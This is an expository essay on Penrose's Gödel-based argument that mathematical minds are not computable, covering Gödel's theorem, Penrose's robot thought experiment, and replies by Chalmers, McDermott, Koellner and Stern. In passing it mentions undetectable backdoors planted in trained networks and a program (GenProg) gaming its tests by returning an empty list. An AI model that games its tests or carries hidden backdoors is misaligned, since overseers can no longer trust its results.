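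These proofs rule out a fast method that works on every network, but people care about the networks that training produces, and those may be much easier to analyze. Training itself is the best precedent. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that finding weights that fit a set of examples is intractable in the worst case, even for a network of three units, yet engineers now train networks with billions of weights every day. Researchers also seldom need the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues noticed a repeating pattern, guessed the procedure and checked it, without searching through subsets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest questions are tractable, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated way to find circuits with provable guarantees.

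The precedent isn't conclusive, since a network can be easy to train and still hard to explain. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how the trainer of certain simple networks could hide a backdoor, which lets someone change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. On standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the network's weights. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide backdoors, so such extreme cases are probably rare unless someone creates them deliberately.

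## Penrose's argument from known mechanisms

Penrose's argument requires only a complete specification of the process used to build the robot, so nobody has to take the robot apart. He tries to derive a contradiction from that specification and a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. He considered this the central argument of *Shadows of the Mind* and was surprised that only Chalmers, out of nine critics, discussed it in detail.

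### Gödel's theorem and programs that never halt

A *formal system* consists of axioms, which need no proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The statements that follow are its theorems, and a computer that runs for ever can list them all. A system is *sound* if its theorems are true. Penrose needs soundness only for P-sentences, which are statements that a particular computation never halts.

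Gödel's theorem implies that no sound formal system proves every true P-sentence. Penrose proves this with an argument about halting programs, which Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, traces to Turing's work of 1937. Penrose numbers all the programs that take a whole number as input and writes $C_q(n)$ for program $q$ running on input $n$. Given a sound system $F$, he constructs a program $A(q,n)$ that goes through the theorems of $F$ and halts if it finds the statement "$C_q(n)$ never halts". Since $F$ is sound, $A(q,n)$ halts only if $C_q(n)$ never halts.

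Now give $A$ the same number twice. The program that runs $A(n,n)$ on input $n$ takes one number, so it is somewhere in the numbered list. Call its number $k$. Then for every $n$

$$C_k(n) = A(n,n), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad C_k(k) = A(k,k)$$

$A(k,k)$ is the same computation as $C_k(k)$, so if $C_k(k)$ halted, $A(k,k)$ would halt too. But $A(k,k)$ halts only if $C_k(k)$ never halts, so $C_k(k)$ never halts. "$C_k(k)$ never halts" is therefore a true P-sentence. $F$ cannot prove it, because if it could, $A(k,k)$ would find the proof and halt, and so $C_k(k)$ would halt. Yet anyone who knows that $F$ is sound can see that the sentence is true.

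A system that includes ordinary arithmetic is sound for P-sentences exactly when it is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Suppose such a system proves that a computation never halts, but the computation halts after 500 steps. The system can also prove that the computation halts, by a proof that goes through those 500 steps, so it is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including false P-sentences.

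Penrose's *Gödel sentence* $G(F)$ states that $F$ is consistent. It is a P-sentence too, since it states that a search through the theorems of $F$ for a contradiction never halts. A consistent $F$ cannot prove $G(F)$. The proof above is simple enough to carry out inside $F$, so $F$ proves "if $F$ is consistent, then $C_k(k)$ never halts". If a consistent $F$ also proved $G(F)$, it would prove that $C_k(k)$ never halts, which it cannot do.

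In the first two printings of the book, Penrose used a condition stronger than consistency and wrongly called the statement of that condition a P-sentence. Feferman pointed out this and several other mistakes but did not think they undermined the argument. Penrose replaced the condition with $G(F)$ in later printings.

### What "knowably sound" leaves open

Suppose mathematicians establish P-sentences by following an algorithm they know is sound. Then they can use the proof above to establish a P-sentence that the algorithm never reaches, so they were not using only that algorithm. Penrose concludes that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. He first learned about Gödel's theorem in a lecture course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, and this simple argument turned him away from a view close to what people now call strong AI.

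Penrose's critics mostly accept the conclusion. Chalmers thinks it is correct, and McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, finds the argument convincing but anticlimactic, because mathematicians make mistakes and nobody would think they use a sound algorithm at all.

Even if they do use one, they may be unable to tell that it is sound. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that for any machine, a person can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove. But to see that $G(F)$ is true, a person has to see that $F$ is consistent. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that the system behind human thought may be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

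A mathematician can inspect each axiom and rule of a textbook system. Chalmers points out that a simulation of a brain would instead take in a statement, compute for a long time and answer yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be about as complicated as the original program. Similarly, someone who has all the weights of a trained network can't tell by reading them whether the network's answers are always right.

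Gödel saw this possibility. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. According to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018), Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses machines but didn't think he could prove it. In a 1972 remark to the logician Hao Wang, quoted in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020), he said there "may exist (and even be empirically discoverable) a theorem-proving machine" that is in fact equivalent to mathematical intuition. But he said nobody could prove that it was equivalent, or even that its theorems about whole numbers were all correct.

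"Empirically discoverable" describes gradient training and evolution well. Engineers might run a learning procedure and find, after years of testing the result, that it was as good as the best mathematicians. They would then have found Gödel's machine without any proof that it was sound.

Penrose doubts that natural selection could have produced his algorithm T, a version of this machine that deals only with P-sentences. To rule out T completely, he needs an argument that works even if nobody can tell by inspection whether T is sound.

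### From the robots to the mechanisms

In sections 3.9 to 3.23 of the book, Penrose therefore turns from the algorithm to the process that could have produced it. He imagines a society of robots that learn mathematics until they are at least as good at it as people. He calls all the mechanisms that go into building them, including their simulated surroundings, *M*. To derive a contradiction, he assumes that *M* is a computation.

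The robots guess and make mistakes, as people do. But when a robot considers a P-sentence established beyond doubt by its own standards, it marks the sentence with a star. Penrose calls the starred assertions *unassailable*. The robots may think about anything, including infinite sets that no computer could list, but they star only P-sentences. Penrose imposed this limit to avoid the paradoxes that arise when a system makes unrestricted statements about its own beliefs.

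Since M is a computation, someone could in principle write a program, hardly longer than M, that runs M from the beginning and prints every sentence the robots star. Rerunning a building process is slow and, as with Olmo 3, doesn't explain how the finished system works. But Penrose needs only a definite list of everything the robots would ever star, and M determines that list even if nobody understands how the robots work.

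The list, together with everything that follows from it by ordinary logic, is a formal system that Penrose calls $Q(M)$. Suppose the builders show the robots M, and the robots believe that M built them. The robots trust the sentences they have starred, so they conclude that $Q(M)$ is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. That sentence is a P-sentence they have established beyond doubt, so they star it. But every starred sentence is in $Q(M)$, and a sound system cannot contain its own Gödel sentence.

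The robots could avoid this contradiction by refusing to believe the builders. Penrose therefore asks them only to suppose that M built them. Some P-sentences will be beyond doubt on that supposition, although the robots might not accept them without it. These sentences, everything in $Q(M)$, and whatever follows logically from them form a larger system, $Q_M(M)$. A computer can list its theorems too, by running M and recording what the robots would conclude from the supposition.

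The robots can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose M built us.
2. Then $Q_M(M)$ contains every P-sentence that we would establish beyond doubt on this supposition.
3. Whatever we establish beyond doubt is true if the supposition is true, so $Q_M(M)$ is sound.
4. By Gödel's theorem, $G(Q_M(M))$ is therefore true, and $Q_M(M)$ does not contain it.
5. But we have just established $G(Q_M(M))$ beyond doubt on this supposition, and it is a P-sentence, so $Q_M(M)$ does contain it.
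6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so M did not build us.

The builders know that M did build the robots. Since the robots' reasoning is supposed to be reliable, Penrose concludes that M could not have produced such robots. The argument does not depend on the details of M, so the same would be true of any mechanisms that someone could specify and show to the robots.

Step 5 makes this version new. In Lucas's argument, a person outside the system sees something that the system cannot prove, whereas here the robots' own reasoning about the system adds a sentence to it. Enlarging the system doesn't help, because $Q_M(M)$ already includes whatever the robots would work out from the supposition.

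In his reply to the critics, Penrose gives a shorter version without robots. A mathematician considers a system $F$ and supposes "I am $F$", meaning that $F$ covers every method of proof available to people. Adding this supposition to $F$ gives $F'$, and the mathematician then reasons about $G(F')$ in the same way. Chalmers had summarised the argument as requiring the mathematician to *know* "I am $F$". Penrose says that supposing it is enough, which makes his conclusion stronger. If he is right, people are not equivalent to any knowable system, whether or not they believe they are.

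The shorter version doesn't mention the building process, but it needs a particular $F$. In the full argument, M provides a way to specify one.

A very simple robot shows how much Penrose's argument depends on a robot's trust in its own soundness. This robot stars every P-sentence that follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and nothing else. A short program can do this, and almost all mathematicians believe that every sentence it stars would be true. Showing the robot its own program leads to no contradiction, because the robot never concludes that all the sentences it stars are true. If it did, it would have to star the Gödel sentence of arithmetic, which does not follow from those axioms. So people can know exactly how they built a sound program. Penrose claims that such a program cannot also trust its own soundness and draw conclusions from that trust.

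### The dialogue with a robot

Section 3.23 retells the argument as a conversation between a human, Albert Imperator, and a robot called the Mathematically Justified Cybersystem, or MJC. The robot is slightly better at mathematics than people. It easily takes in all the computational details of its construction but is slower to appreciate some points of logic. Imperator leads it through the argument until it has to accept that the mechanisms he describes could not have built an infallible robot.

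MJC refuses to doubt its infallibility. It decides that God must have implanted a divine algorithm through the chance elements in its construction, and it goes mad. Imperator has to destroy it and all the other robots.

McDermott asks why MJC couldn't star the Gödel sentence, since it has followed the argument that the sentence is true. If it did, the formal system for its mechanisms would contain the sentence too, and so would prove its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so MJC's trust in its own stars would have led it to star a false sentence.

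McDermott also suggests that MJC could have calmly said, "I guess we must very occasionally make mistakes". This is a much better objection, because Step 3 requires every star to be right. If even one is wrong, $Q_M(M)$ may be inconsistent. Penrose replied that he had left most of his discussion of errors out of the dialogue because it was long and complicated, and because a robot that admitted to serious errors would have needed more humility than he had given MJC.

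### Errors, chance and a vote among robots

People have accepted false proofs. McDermott's example is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Nobody published the flaw until 1890, so mathematicians might well have given the proof a star for eleven years.

Penrose replies that such errors are correctable. He is interested in what mathematicians could establish in principle, with enough time and care. He adds that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the proof that succeeded in 1976. But the robots are specific machines, and $Q_M(M)$ includes the sentences they would actually star, right or wrong, so something has to remove the errors before the robots can trust the system.

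To deal with these errors, Penrose supposes, in a passage that McDermott quotes, that when a robot puts a star on a false sentence, the mistake is at least partly caused by chance, either in the robot's surroundings or inside the robot. Chance creates a second problem, because a robot with random inputs could develop in many different ways, so M no longer determines a single list. Penrose deals with both problems by considering all the possible robots together, a collection he calls the *ensemble*.

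Suppose chance affects a robot only through ten coin tosses. The tosses can fall in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways, so there are 1,024 possible robots. A program with no randomness can run all of them and count the stars for each sentence. If 30 robots star a false P-sentence and the other 994 don't, a majority vote rejects it. With a million tosses there would be about $10^{301{,}030}$ possible robots. Nobody could run that many, but Penrose needs only a program that specifies the result, and that program would still be short.

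A vote doesn't help if most of the robots make the same mistake, as Kempe's readers did when they missed the error in his proof for eleven years. If M gives all the robots a misleading textbook, or a bias towards a certain kind of faulty proof, the false sentence may win the vote. Penrose has to assume that M contains no such shared flaw, or that the robots would eventually find it.

The vote can also reject true sentences. A difficult P-sentence might get a star from only a few of the robots, because most never worked on it. If the vote requires a majority, the ensemble will miss many results that individual robots have proved correctly. Accepting sentences with fewer votes would recover these results but would also let in more errors.

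### McDermott's objections to the ensemble

McDermott finds two serious problems with the ensemble. One is that mathematicians don't work in isolation. A robot might become interested in mathematics because of a teacher it loved at the age of eight, so the simulation has to include the teacher. Some robots might devote themselves to category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, while others might hate it and refuse to work on it. McDermott suspects that Penrose would end up simulating billions of copies of the entire universe and hoping that enough of them contained mathematicians interested in the right question.

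Penrose is willing to allow this, since the argument concerns only what is possible in principle. He can also avoid much of it by stipulation. M already includes the robots' simulated surroundings, so the robots' builders could supply the teachers and set the problems. He would need whole universes only if the robots grew up in the physical world.

McDermott's other objection is harder to answer. He does not grant that the ensemble is a sound reasoner, or that anyone would have grounds for believing so. Most of the computation would go into simulating physics, and it is unclear how an observer would find the mathematicians in it, let alone make sure that they followed the rule about stars. Individual robots might suppose that M built them, but the ensemble is only a collection of separate histories and doesn't suppose anything. The argument requires one reasoner that both makes the supposition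 and trusts the results of the vote.

Penrose could answer that each robot can reason about the vote and conclude that if M built the robots, every sentence that wins the vote is true, and so the Gödel sentence for the vote is true. But this leads to a contradiction only if that Gödel sentence itself wins the vote, so most of the possible robots would have to go through this argument and accept it without any doubt. This requires much more agreement than the original version, in which being good at mathematics seemed to be enough.

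### Why finitely many assertions are enough

Even a very good vote might let one error through, since the robots could star infinitely many sentences. In section 3.20, Penrose argues that only finitely many of them matter. The contradiction concerns one sentence, so the system can ignore every sentence longer than some limit $c$, provided $c$ is large enough to include that one.

The difficulty is that changing the limit also changes the sentence. The Gödel sentence describes the program that lists the system's theorems, and that program has to state the value of $c$. But writing down a number takes very little space: about $\log_2 c$ bits. If the rest of the program takes $s$ bits, its total length is about $s + \log_2 c$. The sentence says that the program never halts when someone gives it its own text as input, so it includes the text twice. It fits within the limit if

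$$2\,(s + \log_2 c) \le c$$

The right-hand side grows much faster than the left, so a large enough $c$ always works. If the description of M were as long as Olmo 3's pretraining text, about 25 terabytes, then $s$ would be roughly $2\times10^{14}$ bits and $c$ about $4\times10^{14}$ bits, or 50 terabytes.

McDermott, who calls this argument "quite ingenious", reconstructs it in a more general form that covers any procedure that is always right about questions up to a given length, provided it has enough time to answer and then revise its answer. For example, human mathematicians might spend 500 years on a question and another 500 looking for errors in their answer. McDermott agrees that every such procedure must miss some true P-sentence, but he denies that Penrose has shown people could easily prove the missing sentence.

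McDermott says that even if AI succeeded completely, someone holding a disc with a program equivalent to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss couldn't construct the sentence that people can prove and the program can't. The construction starts from the whole community of mathematicians and its environment, and requires a proof that the community is reliable whatever random choices it meets.

Penrose dismissed the computerised Gauss as having very little to do with his argument. He has a point, because M describes the whole society of robots from the start. But he doesn't explain how anyone could prove the society is reliable. Instead, he says errors can save the computational view only if a "conspiracy" prevents any computation from removing the errors from a merely finite set.

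The robots could be unable to take step 3 even without a conspiracy. For any finite set of sentences, some program removes exactly the false ones, since it can contain a list of them. But the robots have to find such a program and know beyond doubt that it is the right one. With a limit of 50 terabytes, the set could include up to about $2^{4\times10^{14}}$ sentences. Even if the robots had a perfect filter, they might be unable to establish that it never fails, which step 3 requires.

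### What the argument assumes

In a line-by-line reconstruction, Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, finds that the short version relies on two assumptions about proof: whatever people can prove is true, and once they have proved something, they can also prove that it is provable. Without some restriction on the statements that they cover, these assumptions contradict each other even if nobody mentions machines. The full argument, with the robots and their mechanisms, depends on the following premises:

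1. M is a computation from beginning to end, including the robots' surroundings and any random choices.
2. People can specify M completely and show it to the robots, and the robots can take it in.
3. A program that runs M can recognise which P-sentences the robots have starred, and which they would accept on the supposition that M built them.
4. Those sentences are all true, given the supposition where they rely on it, or else a computation can remove the false ones.
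5. The robots know premise 4 beyond doubt.
6. The robots understand Gödel's theorem, and they count conclusions about their own construction as mathematics, so that these conclusions can be as unassailable as an ordinary proof.
7. Human mathematicians have the abilities that Penrose gives the robots. If those abilities were computational, some knowable M could reproduce them.

Premise 7 extends the conclusion from robots to people. Without it, the argument would at most rule out a society of robots that know how people built them and have justified, complete confidence in their own mathematics. Human mathematicians have no specification of the process that produced them, and many would hesitate to claim that kind of confidence.

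## Replies to Penrose's argument

Penrose's critics accept Gödel's theorem but object to the premises Penrose adds. Some doubt that a reasoner could know which program it runs on. Others ask why robots that did know this should believe every sentence they had starred. The most damaging objection concerns any person or robot that claims to be certain of its own consistency.

### A program too large to read

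In *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, Moravec (1995) replied with a sequel to the dialogue between Albert Imperator and the robot. The robot has only pretended to shut down, and Imperator turns out to be Penrose in a mask. Penrose boasts that people can see that the robots' Gödel sentence is true. The robot answers that he has only named the sentence and outlined a way to derive it. To derive it, he would have to start from a program that has grown through decades of machine learning and is far too large for him to read in a lifetime, and the program's Gödel sentences are even longer.

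Penrose (1996) answers that nobody has to read the finished program, because his argument starts from M. This deals with the objection as Moravec put it. The Gödel sentence might still be enormous, but people often prove things about objects they could never write out. For example, $2^{10^{15}}$ has about 300 trillion digits but is plainly even. Similarly, someone who knows how to construct a system's Gödel sentence and that the system is sound can tell that the sentence is true without reading it.

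The difficulty is knowing that the system is sound. Someone who wanted to check this directly would have to examine the robots' finished programs, and their size again makes them hard to inspect.

### Being a machine without knowing which one

Benacerraf's 1967 reply to Lucas leaves open the possibility that a person is a machine but cannot find out which one. Koellner explains how the logician William Reinhardt formalised this possibility and proved theorems about it in the 1980s. The theorems concern a formal theory of arithmetic and truth, with an added symbol for what people can prove in principle. The theory assumes that people can prove every truth of logic and every consequence of what they can prove, that they prove only truths, and that whenever they can prove something, they can also prove that they can. These people are highly idealised, since some truths of logic have more symbols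 than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants these assumptions because they make it easier to argue that people are not machines.

Three claims that sound alike turn out to have different fates:

| Claim | Can it be added without contradiction? |
|---|---|
| Some machine lists exactly the arithmetical statements people can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| People can prove that some such machine exists | Yes (Timothy Carlson, in 2000) |
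| There is a particular machine that people can prove is the one | No (Reinhardt) |

The difference between the second and third claims is like the difference between knowing that someone in a room is the oldest and knowing who that person is. The first claim leads to no contradiction, so nobody can refute it from these assumptions.

Lucas needed people to be able to tell which formal systems are consistent, and Koellner shows how difficult that can be. He adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The resulting system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, so checking its consistency means settling the hypothesis, which nobody had done when Koellner wrote in 2018. The same problem arises for every P-sentence that nobody has settled.

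These theorems refute Lucas's argument but not Penrose's newer one. Penrose's robots only have to suppose that M built them, and they apply the words "true" and "provable" to statements that contain those words, which Reinhardt's framework doesn't allow.

Chalmers adds a distinction between what a reasoner can work out from inside and what it can learn by outside investigation. Suppose neuroscientists scan a mathematician's brain and discover that a system F captures her reasoning. She has learned this through her senses, so she has information that F did not contain. She might even learn in this way that F is consistent, and conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. There would be a contradiction only if F could reach this conclusion "wholly under its own steam". Moravec's robot relies on the same distinction. It explains that it can certify the Gödel sentence of the robot society, which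 the society cannot do, because it runs a separate system for checking proofs.

Penrose designed his new argument to close this gap. The larger system $Q_M(M)$ already includes whatever follows from supposing that M built the robots, so it contains the information that was previously outside the system. M can also include the conversation in which the builders reveal M, since a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text. Chalmers's distinction is therefore a strong reply to Penrose's earlier argument but a weaker one to this version.

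### An algorithm that changes over time

People reason somewhat differently after they learn something new. The philosopher William Seager has discussed an algorithm that changes over time in this way. *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995) describes a related ambiguity in F, which could stand for a mathematician's inborn ability to reason, for a "snapshot" of the brain at one instant, including everything learned so far, or for the limit of all that the mathematician could ever know.

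The contradiction disappears if each system captures the robot's stars only at a particular time. Let $F_1$ be the system that captures them on Monday. On Tuesday the builders show the robot $F_1$. It decides that $F_1$ is sound and stars $G(F_1)$. Its stars now belong to a larger system, $F_2$, which contains $G(F_1)$ but not $G(F_2)$. On Wednesday it can learn about $F_2$, and so on. The robot can be a computer throughout and always know which system captured its stars the day before.

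But M produces each day's robot, and $Q(M)$ collects the starred assertions of all of them. Penrose's argument is about the recipe, which stays the same while a network's weights change throughout training. So the robots in Seager's case escape the argument only if new information keeps arriving from outside M, or if they can trust each day's system without trusting the whole series at once.

McCullough gives an example that makes the second option seem less strange. A mathematician starts with the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, sees that they are consistent, and adds their Gödel sentence as a new axiom. The enlarged theory seems just as safe, so he adds its Gödel sentence too. After a while he notices that he is repeating himself and combines all these theories into one, the Omega theory. This also has a Gödel sentence, so he goes on to a second Omega theory, a third, and eventually a theory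 that combines all the Omega theories. Every step looks safe, and he can keep going. But if he ever formalises the whole of his reasoning, including his habit of concluding that the latest theory is consistent, the resulting theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

### From listing the stars to trusting them

A computer given M can list every sentence the robots would ever star, but M does not establish that those sentences are true. Penrose thinks the robots must believe the sentences are true, because a mathematician could not reasonably disbelieve the basis of their own most secure beliefs.

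McDermott thinks Penrose's argument confuses two things that people call formal systems: the rules for how a computer passes from one state to the next, and a theory of mathematics with axioms and theorems. He imagines a program that answers any statement P by printing "P and not-P". The program's rules are consistent, since they never put the computer into two states at once, but its output contradicts itself when read as mathematics. Similarly, a neural network can do all its multiplications and additions correctly and still give 18 instead of 17 as the remainder when 50 + 80 is divided by 113. McDermott says that if someone showed him a program and claimed it embodied him, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct.

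Penrose can correctly reply that $Q(M)$ is a theory of mathematics, built from the robots' stars and not from the rules that move the computer from state to state. McDermott's distinction therefore does not prevent the construction of $Q(M)$, but it does remove the reason for believing in it. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting stars would put every P-sentence into $Q(M)$, including the false ones. The robots might still do good mathematics, just as McDermott's program, with a small change, could answer sensibly about the shape of the earth and contradict itself about everything else.

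The robots also can't necessarily check $Q(M)$ one rule at a time. As Chalmers points out, learned systems such as neural networks can't be divided into axioms and rules the way a textbook system can. A lemma by the logician William Craig gives a way to turn any program that lists statements into a system with checkable axioms, but checking them can help very little. Suppose the third statement the program accepts is "7 is prime". Craig's method makes the corresponding axiom "7 is prime and 7 is prime and 7 is prime". To check that this is an axiom, a person counts three repetitions, runs the program until it has accepted three statements, and sees whether the third is "7 is prime". This confirms that the program accepted the statement, but not that the statement is true.

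Chalmers thinks people could reliably use some complicated rule without being able to see by analysis that it is valid. They might do this when they keep adding Gödel sentences to their theories.

Penrose answers that mathematicians are really doing what they think they are doing, and not following an unfathomable algorithm, so their methods must be open to inspection. But someone can check every line of a proof without knowing what their neurons did to find it or recognise it as correct, so this doesn't rule out that they are unknowingly following an algorithm. He also warns that nearly all detailed science depends on mathematics and would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound.

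The warning conflates being mostly right with never being wrong. Bertrand Russell found a paradox in Gottlob Frege's formal theory of sets, which showed that the theory was inconsistent. Mathematicians repaired the foundations and science carried on. Penrose himself describes Frege's attempt as very influential in a positive way. Science requires mathematics to be reliable and open to correction, but Penrose's argument requires every relevant starred sentence to be true and the robots to be certain of this.

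The way the robots were produced gives them another reason for doubt. Selection and training favour whatever scores well. If M rewarded robots for starring sentences that passed some test, they might learn to exploit gaps in the test, much as GenProg made a sorting program pass its tests by having it return an empty list. A robot that studied M carefully could end up trusting its own starred sentences less.

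### Certainty about one's own consistency

The objections so far leave open whether an unusually careful reasoner could be certain of being consistent. Chalmers, developing a suggestion from McCullough, argues that this certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a computer.

In the derivation, $\vdash A$ means that the reasoner can assert $A$ beyond doubt, $B(A)$ is the statement that the reasoner believes $A$, and "false" stands for any contradiction. The reasoner knows ordinary arithmetic.

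| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If $\vdash A$, then $\vdash B(A)$ | Assumption: whoever can assert something can assert that they believe it |
| 2 | $\vdash (B(A) \wedge B(A \to C)) \to B(C)$ | Assumption: the reasoner knows that they draw simple conclusions |
| 3 | $\vdash B(A) \to B(B(A))$ | Assumption: the reasoner knows line 1 |
| 4 | $\vdash \neg B(\text{false})$ | Assumption: the reasoner is certain of being consistent |
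| 5 | $\vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G)$ | The construction of $G$ |
| 6 | $\vdash B(G) \to B(\neg B(G))$ | Lines 1, 2 and 5 |
| 7 | $\vdash B(G) \to B(B(G))$ | Line 3 |
| 8 | $\vdash B(G) \to B(\text{false})$ | Lines 2, 6 and 7 |
| 9 | $\vdash B(\text{false}) \to B(G)$ | Line 2, since anything follows from a contradiction |
| 10 | $\vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg B(\text{false})$ | Lines 5, 8 and 9 |
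| 11 | $\vdash B(G)$ | Lines 1, 4 and 10 |
| 12 | $\vdash B(\text{false})$ | Lines 8 and 11 |

The sentence $G$ in line 5 is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it. Arithmetic allows such a sentence for the same reason it allowed the program $C_k(k)$, which works on its own number. By lines 6 to 8, a reasoner who believed $G$ would believe both that they believe it and that they don't. So a consistent reasoner doesn't believe $G$, which makes $G$ true. A reasoner who is certain they are consistent can follow this argument and therefore comes to believe $G$, so line 12 contradicts line 4.

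Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong premise. Penrose assumes that the robots are computational and that they know they are sound, reaches a contradiction, and rejects the first assumption. But Chalmers derives a contradiction from the second assumption alone, and no line of his derivation mentions a computer or a formal system. He therefore rejects the second assumption and holds that people may be sound but cannot know it unassailably.

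McCullough illustrates this with a thought experiment. Scientists attach probes to someone's brain, and a light marked "no" flashes whenever the person believes that the answer to a question is no. The scientists ask, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person believes that it won't, it flashes, and the belief is wrong. So if all the person's beliefs are correct, the light stays off and the right answer is no, but the person can't believe it. Thinking harder doesn't help, because concluding "My beliefs are always correct, so the answer must be no" would make the light flash.

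McCullough also gives a mathematical example, the theory made by adding every true statement of arithmetic to the standard axioms of set theory. No computer could list this theory's theorems, but set theory can define what it is to be one of them, and that is enough for Gödel's proof to apply. So if the theory is consistent, it can't prove that it is. McCullough concludes that this is a problem for Penrose's hope that a future physics will explain the mind. If that physics gives a mathematical description of what people find beyond doubt, a version of the same argument will apply to the description, whether or not it is computable. So either people can't be certain of their own soundness, or no mathematical theory can describe them.

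### Restricting the robots to P-sentences

Penrose replies that Chalmers and McCullough get their contradiction by letting the reasoner make assertions about anything, whereas his robots star only P-sentences. He compares this restriction to a familiar one in mathematics, where people can safely reason about sets of numbers, and sets of those sets, but get a contradiction from reasoning about the set of all sets.

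His example is an imaginary reasoner that asserts a P-sentence if and only if the sentence is true. No computer could do this, so Penrose calls it an oracle, following Turing. In private, the oracle can reflect that it asserts only truths, and no contradiction follows. The sentence that would cause a contradiction is true exactly when it isn't a true P-sentence. But denying that a P-sentence is true means saying that some computation does halt, and a statement of that kind is not a P-sentence, so the oracle never has to assert it.

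The restriction gives no such protection if the reasoner is a computer. The troublesome sentence can be "the robots never star this sentence". A program can list all the robots' stars, so the sentence means that a search through the list will never find it, which makes it a P-sentence. A restricted reasoner that trusts itself therefore runs into a contradiction if it is a computer, but need not otherwise. This is the contrast Penrose wanted, and it shows that Chalmers's derivation doesn't settle the matter by itself.

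The contrast establishes that no computer that can follow Gödel's reasoning can be both sound and certain of its own soundness. A defender of AI already believes that, since it is close to Gödel's own theorem. To extend the argument to people, Penrose needs people to be certain of their own soundness, and to be right. The oracle has this certainty because he defined it that way, but he can't settle the question for people by definition. Anyone who thinks people are computational will expect them to lack such certainty or to be mistaken in having it. McCullough remarks that even if Penrose can't imagine being wrong about his firmest mathematical beliefs, his reasoning could still be computable, though nobody could ever convince him of it.

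The restriction also doesn't fully answer McCullough's worry about physics. Penrose points out that the argument works again one level up, with statements such as "this program halts on every input". There it would count against the mind being an ordinary computer with access to his oracle, and it can then be repeated for stronger oracles. Penrose says he knows that the argument can go much further and would be interested to learn how far. If it can be repeated without limit, the physics he hopes for would have to be beyond all of these levels, not just beyond computers.

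### Does the restricted argument still work?

Several logicians have tried to write out the short version of the argument in full, to see whether any restriction both avoids paradox and keeps Penrose's conclusion. Stern starts with no restriction, and the argument's two assumptions about proof then contradict each other. Let $D$ be a sentence that is true exactly when people can't prove it. If people could prove $D$, it would be true, and so they couldn't prove it. Therefore they can't prove $D$, which makes $D$ true, but this reasoning is itself a proof of $D$.

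Penrose himself proposes the obvious remedy of applying the two assumptions only to statements of arithmetic, which include all P-sentences. Stern finds that two steps of the argument then fail. The first goes from "F is sound" to "F together with the statement 'I am F' is sound". The added statement is about what people can prove, not about numbers, so the restricted assumptions don't cover it. In the second, the mathematician treats "if I am F, then $G(F')$ is true" as something people have proved, but this conditional also mentions human proof. The robots' version has the same problem, though less obviously. When a robot accepts a P-sentence on the supposition that M built it, it has established a conditional whose first half is not a P-sentence.

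Stern credits the philosopher Stewart Shapiro with observing that a hierarchy doesn't help either. If one separated proofs about arithmetic from proofs about those proofs, and so on upwards, the difficulty would return at each level, and the argument would never reach a conclusion about everything people can prove.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) allows "true" and "provable" to apply to statements that contain those words, but uses a theory of truth by Feferman that is designed to avoid paradox. Adding human provability to this theory gives a system called DTK, in which Koellner proves Gödel's 1951 conclusion that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He also proves that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, and that neither half of Gödel's conclusion is provable or refutable in it. The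 result still holds when he strengthens the assumptions about human proof, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would alter it.

The invalid steps apply the rules for introducing "true" and "provable" to statements that DTK treats as indeterminate. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2022) argue, against Koellner, that both steps become legitimate when the statements are interpreted as ranging over arithmetic alone. Penrose's whole case concerns P-sentences, which belong to arithmetic, and he wanted to show that no formal system can derive all the arithmetical truths people know. Corradini and Galvan reach the weaker conclusion that if a formal system can derive all those truths, people know at least one truth outside arithmetic that it can't derive.

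In a later paper, *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2024) set out the limits of the result more fully. They say the restricted proof shows, under certain conditions, that what a formal system derives always differs from what people can know. People might know something that the system can't derive, or the system might derive everything people can know and more, in which case people could never settle whether it was consistent. The second possibility is compatible with a machine that is better at mathematics than any human being.

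Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, uses a different theory of truth, KF, to prove outright that the mind is not a machine. The proof uses the liar sentence $\lambda$, "this sentence is not true". Suppose a machine lists everything people can prove and uses ordinary logic. Then people can prove "$\lambda$ or not $\lambda$". Whatever they prove is true, and in KF an "or" statement is true only if one of its halves is. If $\lambda$ is true, then $\lambda$ does not hold, because it states that it isn't true. If "not $\lambda$" is true, $\lambda$ does not hold either. So $\lambda$ does not hold, which means it is true. But in KF whatever is true holds. This is a contradiction, so there is no such machine.

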